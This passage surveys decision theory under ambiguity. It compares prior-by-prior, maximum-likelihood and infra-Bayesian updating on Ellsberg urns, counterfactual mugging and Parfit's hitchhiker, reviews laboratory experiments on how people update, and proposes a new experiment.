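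A variant of an example by Appel and Kosoy makes it clearer why a worthless ticket could matter. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has two hypotheses about its reward but assigns them no probabilities. Under the "copy" hypothesis, it receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the "reverse" hypothesis, it receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

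| Plan | Value under "copy" | Value under "reverse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens. The coin then lands heads, which had probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so the agent has learned nothing about which is true. Saying "heads" now guarantees at least 0.1, while saying "tails" guarantees nothing. An agent that updates prior by prior says "heads". The infra-Bayesian agent adds what it expected from the tails branch, 0.5 under "copy" and 0.25 under "reverse", and still says "tails". If "copy" is true, it receives 0, a risk it accepted because of money it would have won if the coin had landed tails.

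The infra-Bayesian choice looks better if the agent plays many rounds under the same hypothesis and learns its winnings only at the end. About half the tosses then land tails, so the agent actually receives the payoffs that the off-history term represents. Always saying "tails" brings an average of at least about 0.5 per round, while naming the side that came up may bring only 0.3. If someone draws repeatedly from the same urn and replaces the ball each time, the red plan pays about 2/3 per draw whatever the urn contains, while the black plan may pay as little as 7/12.

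In a single round, the agent never receives the payoffs from the other branch, so this argument does not apply. The defence then rests on the claim that the agent's original preferences should still guide its choices. Kosoy offers a practical reason to respect those preferences when designing learning algorithms. Researchers prove guarantees about an algorithm's performance as judged from its starting point, so an algorithm built to meet those guarantees should stay consistent with that starting point. Kosoy accepts that this reason can fail, for example when the earlier self has grounds to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own.

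### Planning around a later self

Siniscalchi still requires the agent to ignore unrealised payoffs but lets it foresee its own reversals. This approach, called consistent planning, goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. The agent first works out what it will do at the last choices in the tree. It then chooses at each earlier point among the plans that its later self will carry out.

Suppose yellow pays 1, and before the draw the agent can either take a sure 0.6 or wait for the announcement and then bet. Waiting would be worth 2/3 if the agent could rely on itself to bet on red. But a prior-by-prior updater will bet on black, so waiting is worth only 7/12, about 0.58. A consistent planner foresees this and takes the 0.6. An agent with the same preferences but no foresight waits, intending to bet on red, and then bets on black. The infra-Bayesian agent also waits, but it bets on red as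 planned.

Consistent planning thus keeps the agent from being surprised by its own behaviour but does not recover the 2/3, so the agent would give up some payoff for a way to commit itself to red.

Economists often interpret consistent planning as a game between successive selves of the same person. Siniscalchi shows that it also follows from assumptions about one individual's preferences over decision trees, and that those preferences, observed beforehand, are enough to infer how the agent expects to choose later. For example, if the agent would pay to have the bet on black removed from the menu it will face after "not yellow", an observer can infer that it expects to choose black over red.

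Plan-dependent agents also have a planning problem, because a plan can be optimal on every branch, given what it prescribes on the others, without being the best plan overall. This can happen to the earlier agent, which holds a bet on heads and is offered 0.55 for it after hearing "match" or "no match", if it knows about the offer in advance. Never selling is worth 0.5, selling after only one of the messages is worth 0.475, and selling after both is worth 0.55. So if the agent plans to keep the bet on one branch, it prefers to keep it on the other too, even though selling on both would be better.

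An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has to compare whole plans beforehand, because it cannot find the best one just by checking that it would be willing to carry out each part. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, characterise the preferences that avoid this problem, for which every consistent plan is optimal beforehand. Their analysis allows preferences after the news to depend on unrealised payoffs.

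### Paying to avoid information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that ambiguity-averse agents can be averse to information. For instance, when yellow pays 1, a prior-by-prior updater would pay up to 1/12 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow before it bets, because the announcement lowers its prospects from 2/3 to 7/12.

The agent wants to commit to a bet before hearing "not yellow" so that it doesn't have to choose afterwards, but it does not dislike all information. If someone told it the exact colour of the ball, it could win every time, so its prospects would be worth 1. Hearing "not yellow" would also do it no harm if it had already placed an irrevocable bet on red.

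Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, identifies the part of dynamic consistency that prevents this aversion. Full dynamic consistency requires that, for two acts f and g that agree off E, the agent prefers f to g after learning E if and only if it preferred f beforehand. Galanis proves that information always has non-negative value exactly when a later preference for f implies an earlier one. The prior-by-prior agent violates this condition, because after "not yellow" it prefers the bet on black, although it preferred the red plan beforehand.

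In the proof, Galanis lets preferences after E depend on the act the agent chose beforehand, provided that choosing an act never makes it less attractive compared with the alternatives. The infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to avoid the announcement, because after hearing it the agent can still carry out the plan it would have followed without it. In the urn, the announcement has zero value to this agent, since it bets on red either way.

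Galanis also proposes a weaker standard that some ambiguity-averse agents can meet even though they sometimes prefer less information. Information is weakly valuable if the agent prefers a mixture of its informed and uninformed choices to the uninformed choice alone. The prior-by-prior agent fails this test in the urn example. If the mixture gives a share s to the black plan (the informed choice) and the rest to the red plan (the uninformed choice), it pays s on black, 1 − s on red and 1 on yellow. Its worst-case value is 2/3 − s/12, so any share of the informed choice makes the agent worse off. The agent would pass only if the two choices hedged each other.

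An agent with the Ellsberg preferences in this urn therefore faces one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's two objections. If the agent counts the payoff on yellow, its behaviour resembles honouring a sunk cost. If it ignores that payoff, the agent may pay to avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the Ellsberg preferences are not rational. They suggest that people have a habit of avoiding ambiguous bets, which serves them well when someone else could manipulate the odds, and that they misapply this habit to urns. Siniscalchi instead sees the odd behaviour as the result of trade-offs that ambiguity makes unavoidable. The urn example alone cannot decide between these views, because both sides agree on how the agent will behave.

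### When the other branch depends on the agent's policy

The agent's choice between black and red has no effect on what yellow would have paid. In other problems, someone predicts how the agent would choose and acts on the prediction. The agent's policy, meaning what it would choose in every situation it might face, can then change the payoffs on branches the agent never reaches. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" problems of this kind, including counterfactual mugging.

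In counterfactual mugging, a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a small payment. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a large prize, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Let the utilities be 0 for having paid, 0.01 for no change and 1 for the prize. The coin lands tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

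In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a hitchhiker is stranded in a desert, and a driver will take them to the city only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. In Appel's version, the driver's prediction is right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert has utility 0, reaching the city and paying has utility 0.4, and reaching the city without paying has utility 0.5. The hitchhiker is now in the city and must decide whether to pay.

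The simple form of the infra-Bayesian update fixes the payoffs off the event while the agent compares acts on it. This does not work here, because those payoffs change with the agent's policy. Appel and Kosoy therefore give each policy its own set of a-measures. After an observation, the agent cuts down the measures and adds the off-history terms for each policy separately. It then subtracts the same number and divides by the same number for every policy, which preserves their order. The values before this normalisation are:

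| Problem | Policy | Value from the branch that happened | Off-history term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × 0 = 0 | 0.396 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.005 |

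The agent pays in both problems, but for different reasons. In counterfactual mugging, it pays because of the off-history term. Without that term, it would compare 0 for paying with 0.005 for refusing, and refuse. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the off-history term is 0 under both policies because dying is the worst outcome. The agent pays because its chance of reaching the city is 0.99 if its policy is to pay and 0.01 if its policy is to refuse. If it rescaled each policy's probabilities to sum to 1, it would compare 0.4 for paying with 0.5 for refusing, and refuse. The driver would probably have predicted this and left it in the desert.

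The off-history term can change a choice only if it differs between priors or between policies. It differs between priors in the urn where yellow pays 1, and between policies in counterfactual mugging, even though the agent's beliefs there are unambiguous.

An expected-utility agent that chooses its policy in advance and sticks to it, as updateless decision theory recommends, also pays in both problems, so paying does not require a set of priors. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to update that agrees with the advance choice and also works for ambiguous beliefs. The calculations assume that the agent already has the right description of the problem, and Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that learning such a description is a separate question.

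Appel and Kosoy also tried to express these problems as sets of ordinary environments, which are easier to build algorithms for. In each environment, the predictor has already made a fixed prediction, and the agent receives a very high reward if it does anything that contradicts that prediction. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it should then be able to ignore environments with wrong predictions.

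This works for counterfactual mugging even if the special reward is only 1. Paying is worth 0.5 if the prediction is right and 0.505 if it is wrong, so the worst case is still 0.5. It works less well for the hitchhiker, because a driver who wrongly predicts a refusal usually leaves the agent in the desert, where it cannot prove the driver wrong. The worst-case value of paying falls from 0.396 to 0.01, while refusing is still worth 0.005. With a perfect predictor, both values fall to 0 and the agent has no reason to pay. A larger special reward fixes the problem when the predictor is 99% accurate. Giving each policy its own set of a-measures works at either accuracy, and with a perfect predictor, paying is then worth 0.4 and refusing 0.

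The hitchhiker's payment is easier to defend than the one in counterfactual mugging. A hitchhiker who pays is alive, and would probably have died under a different policy. An agent that pays after tails has only lost money, and its reason for paying is a prize it would have received on heads.

Neither problem fits into Hammond's trees, where the payoffs on one branch cannot depend on what the agent would choose on another. So someone can accept Hammond's premises for ordinary trees and still think the agent should pay the predictor. A good case for paying also would not show that the agent should count the payoff on yellow in the urn problem, because nobody there is predicting its choice.

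## What people do when ambiguous information arrives

Economists have run versions of the urn problem in the laboratory to see which update rule describes people best. In the urn experiments, most ambiguity-averse subjects reverse their plans, as prior-by-prior updating predicts. The same rule predicts that they will lower their valuations when they receive a message of unknown reliability, but most of them do not.

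### Prior-by-prior against maximum likelihood

The earliest of these tests, *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs* (Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues, 2000), involved 106 economics students. They bet on the color of a ball to be drawn from an urn that held 30 red balls and 60 that were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A correct bet won an imaginary 1,000 French francs. The students chose between red and blue, and then between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". About two-thirds gave the ambiguity-averse answers, red and "blue or yellow". They then chose between red and blue again, after learning that someone had drawn a ball and that it was not yellow.

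As with the 120-ball urn, prior-by-prior updating predicts a bet on red, the colour whose number is known, and maximum-likelihood updating predicts a switch to blue. Cohen and colleagues counted 76 subjects whose answers a single prior could not explain. Of those subjects, 42 (55%) chose red, 22 (29%) chose blue, and 12 were indifferent or could not decide.

This is better evidence against maximum likelihood than for prior-by-prior updating. Yellow paid nothing in either choice between red and blue, so a subject who kept to the original plan would also have chosen red. The infra-Bayesian update and Hanany and Klibanoff's rules therefore make the same prediction as prior-by-prior updating.

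The type of news may also matter. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had proposed prior-by-prior updating for news that only narrows attention to some outcomes of a draw, and maximum likelihood updating for news that is evidence about the urn itself. Cohen and colleagues thought their announcement was a mixture of both types of news.

### Keeping the plan or ignoring the other branch

An experiment can separate plan-keeping from prior-by-prior updating only if it also includes a bet in which the discarded colour pays. *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) added such a bet. Its 90 subjects in Mannheim bet on the colour of a ball from a bucket of 30 table-tennis balls, 10 yellow and 20 blue or green, and won €4 for each correct bet. They chose between yellow and blue twice, once with green paying nothing and once with green paying €4. They then made the same two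 choices assuming that the ball was not green.

A subject was dynamically consistent if both answers stayed the same after the news, and consequentialist if both answers after the news named the same colour. Dominiak and colleagues dropped six subjects who reported no strength of preference for at least one of their choices. The 46 ambiguity-averse subjects among the remaining 84 could not satisfy both principles. Thirty-five satisfied only consequentialism, six only dynamic consistency, and five neither. Subjects answering at random would satisfy consequentialism 50% of the time and dynamic consistency 25% of the time, but the actual gap was much wider.

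Of the 35 consequentialists, 29 bet on yellow both times, as prior-by-prior updating predicts, and six bet on blue both times, as maximum likelihood predicts. This result supports prior-by-prior updating more strongly than what Cohen and colleagues found, because it leaves out the subjects who may only have been keeping their plans.

However, the evidence against plan-dependent rules is weaker than it looks. Each question had its own draw, and the subjects knew in advance that for the last two questions the experimenters would redraw until the ball was not green. They could never collect the €4 on green in those questions, so both offered the same bet. With redrawing, the chance that the final ball is yellow is the probability of yellow divided by the probability of "not green", which is also the Bayesian posterior. An infra-Bayesian agent that took the redraws into account from the start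 would therefore bet like a prior-by-prior updater. Eleven of the ambiguity-averse subjects switched the colour they bet on between the two questions, six in the direction of their original plan and five in the opposite direction, which is about what careless answers would produce.

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) gave subjects real information about the card drawn and did not redraw cards. The 157 subjects, in Rotterdam, bet on a card from a bag of 200. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the rest were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The even-numbered cards had the same composition. A correct bet paid €10, and each subject was paid for one decision, which a sealed envelope had fixed in advance.

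Subjects first chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67 cards, however many are blue. Betting on red for both wins on 66. The subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. Those who learned it was odd could no longer offset a bet on blue with one on yellow, so blue had an unknown chance of winning, while red had a 33% chance.

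Subjects violated dynamic consistency if their final choice of colour differed from the one they had planned for that case. They violated consequentialism if it differed from their choice in an earlier problem, which used a similar bag of 100 cards and involved no news, though swaps between blue and yellow did not count. Among the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism.

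These figures understate how often people abandon a hedge. Many subjects had bet on red in both cases from the start, despite the missing card, so they had no reason to switch. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who chose the hedge, 17 switched to red after the news and only four kept their plan. An infra-Bayesian agent would have kept it, because in the bags where the remaining bet wins least often, the planned bet on the other half of the cards would have won most often.

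This is the best evidence so far that people do not count unrealised payoffs, but it has limits. When the subjects made their plans, they did not know they would receive news and choose again. The hedge was worth only 5 cents more than betting on red twice, so some subjects may not have bothered to work out how it protected them. The test of consequentialism also assumes that the subjects saw the two bags as alike, although different people had filled them.

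The Rotterdam results cannot show whether people foresee their reversals, because the second choice came as a surprise to the subjects. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* addresses that question by sorting subjects into resolute choosers, naive choosers who lack foresight, and consistent planners, whom it calls sophisticated. It rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects.

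Some people who are neutral towards ambiguity also fail to update by Bayes' rule. In Mannheim, 11 of the 32 ambiguity-neutral subjects violated at least one principle, and in Rotterdam about a fifth violated dynamic consistency. Suleymanov concludes that a person's response to ambiguous news is separate from their attitude to ambiguity. *Conservative Updating* (2021) suggests that another cause is people giving too much weight to their old beliefs after hearing news. Such people can violate both principles at once, as 13 of the Mannheim subjects did.

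### Messages that may be false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether ambiguous news makes people value a bet less. Their subjects, 91 Princeton undergraduates, priced a $20 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. In a later question, a computer named a colour for the ball before they priced the bet. Whether it named the right colour depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of two colours.

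This problem is like the one with the fair coin and the message "match" or "no match", so prior-by-prior updating predicts that ambiguity-averse subjects will lower their price whichever colour the computer names. Maximum likelihood updating predicts the same fall, because both messages have probability 1/2 under every prior.

Shishkin and Ortoleva analysed 89 subjects, of whom 35 were ambiguity-averse. After the message, 57% of these 35 kept their price the same, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. The order of the urns had some effect. Of those who started with the 50–50 urn, 39% lowered their price, compared with 17% of those who started with the ambiguous one, but these groups were small. The ambiguity-averse subjects had priced a bet on an ambiguous urn a median of $2.50 below the same bet on the 50–50 urn, but the size of this gap was not robustly related to their reaction to the message.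 The experiment also asked what subjects would pay to receive or avoid the message. About half of the ambiguity-averse group put its value at zero, and 37% would have paid to avoid it.

Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that Hanany and Klibanoff's approach fits the result. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned its prices for both messages would not lower its price either, but neither would someone who ignored the message. Of the 17 ambiguity-seeking subjects, 59% raised their price, so they did not ignore it. Shishkin and Ortoleva therefore suggest that people may choose to process a message only when it could benefit them.

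The result does not require giving up consequentialism either. In *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, Tang (2020) proposes a rule in which the agent finds, for each outcome, the highest probability that any prior gives to that outcome together with the message, then rescales these numbers to sum to 1. In the Princeton experiment the two colours get equal numbers, so each keeps a probability of 1/2. The rule also predicts the weak reactions to signals of unknown accuracy that Yucheng Liang found in another experiment. But it applies only when the agent starts with a single prior over whatever determines its payoff, so it makes no prediction for the urns in Mannheim and Rotterdam.

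Other people may not react because they have not worked out what the message implies. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) found in *Reacting to ambiguous messages* that ambiguity in messages significantly affected subjects who were proficient at Bayesian updating. Their experiment used three messages, one of them informative, and Shishkin and Ortoleva note that this design cannot test dilation.

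### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Taken at face value, the Princeton subjects behaved as if they kept their plans, while those in Mannheim and Rotterdam abandoned theirs. Ambiguity-averse people may simply look for the number the experimenter has told them and bet on it, which could explain most of both results. In Mannheim they would bet on yellow after the news, and in Rotterdam they would switch to red. In Princeton they would value the bet by the urn's 50–50 composition and disregard the message. This habit would also explain why 43 of the Rotterdam subjects bet on red in both cases when a hedge offered an extra winning card. None of the experiments tested this conjecture.

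The studies also measure behaviour differently, so inattention favours opposite principles in the two designs. A subject who pays no attention to the news looks dynamically consistent in Princeton, while one who pays no attention to the earlier plan looks consequentialist in Rotterdam.

Evidence about behaviour matters more for predicting what people will do than for deciding which rule an agent ought to use. For example, economists' schemes for gaining an advantage by sending ambiguous messages rely on receivers whose beliefs dilate, but most of the ambiguity-averse subjects in Princeton did not behave that way. Even better measurements would not settle which rule an agent ought to use, because the fact that 43 people in Rotterdam gave up a winning card is not a reason to recommend doing so.

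### A direct test of the off-history term

None of these experiments varies only the payment on the discarded colour while keeping it possible to receive that payment. Dominiak and colleagues came closest, but their redraws meant nobody could receive the payment on green after the news.

An experiment with the 120-ball urn could provide the missing test. The experimenter would tell subjects that 40 balls are black and that the other 80 include at least 30 red and at least 30 yellow, which matches the agent's usual set of priors. Before the draw, the experimenter would randomly assign each subject a payoff of 0, 1/2 or 1 on yellow. Payoffs could be chances of winning a fixed prize, so that 1/2 means a 50% chance.

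The experimenter then draws one ball. If it is yellow, the subject receives the assigned payoff and the round ends. Otherwise, the subject hears "not yellow", chooses between black and red, and states the sure payoff they consider as good as each bet. Subjects should know the whole procedure from the start. They should make the choice after hearing "not yellow", because asking them in advance what they would do would reveal only their plans.

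Everyone who hears "not yellow" has the same information, options and money, whatever yellow would have paid. If a subject's set of priors covers the whole permitted range, the rules predict these sure payoffs:

| Rule | Yellow would have paid 0 | Yellow would have paid 1/2 | Yellow would have paid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | Black 4/9, red 3/7 | Black 4/9, red 3/7 | Black 4/9, red 3/7 |
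| Maximum likelihood | Black 4/9, red 5/9 | Black 4/9, red 5/9 | Black 4/9, red 5/9 |
| Infra-Bayesian | Black 4/7, red 3/7 | Black 4/9, red 4/9 | Black 4/9, red 5/9 |

Comparing the payoffs of 0 and 1 shows whether people switch from black to red, which both infra-Bayesian updating and Hanany and Klibanoff's rules predict. Including the payoff of 1/2 makes the infra-Bayesian prediction more specific. The value of black should fall as the payoff rises from 0 to 1/2 and then stay the same, while the value of red should rise mostly between 1/2 and 1.

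Subjects who would have won on yellow might also bet differently out of disappointment. To check for this, the experimenter could repeat the test with an urn known to contain 40 balls of each colour. All three rules then reduce to Bayes' rule, so the payoff on yellow should have no effect. Another group could face the ambiguous urn with redraws after yellow, so that the off-history payment is still described but never made.

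The experiment would have to be large. In Mannheim, only six of the 84 subjects kept an ambiguity-averse plan after the news. If the same share did so here, the proportion betting on red might rise from about 30% when yellow pays 0 to 37% when it pays 1. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would require about 700 people in each group who hear "not yellow".
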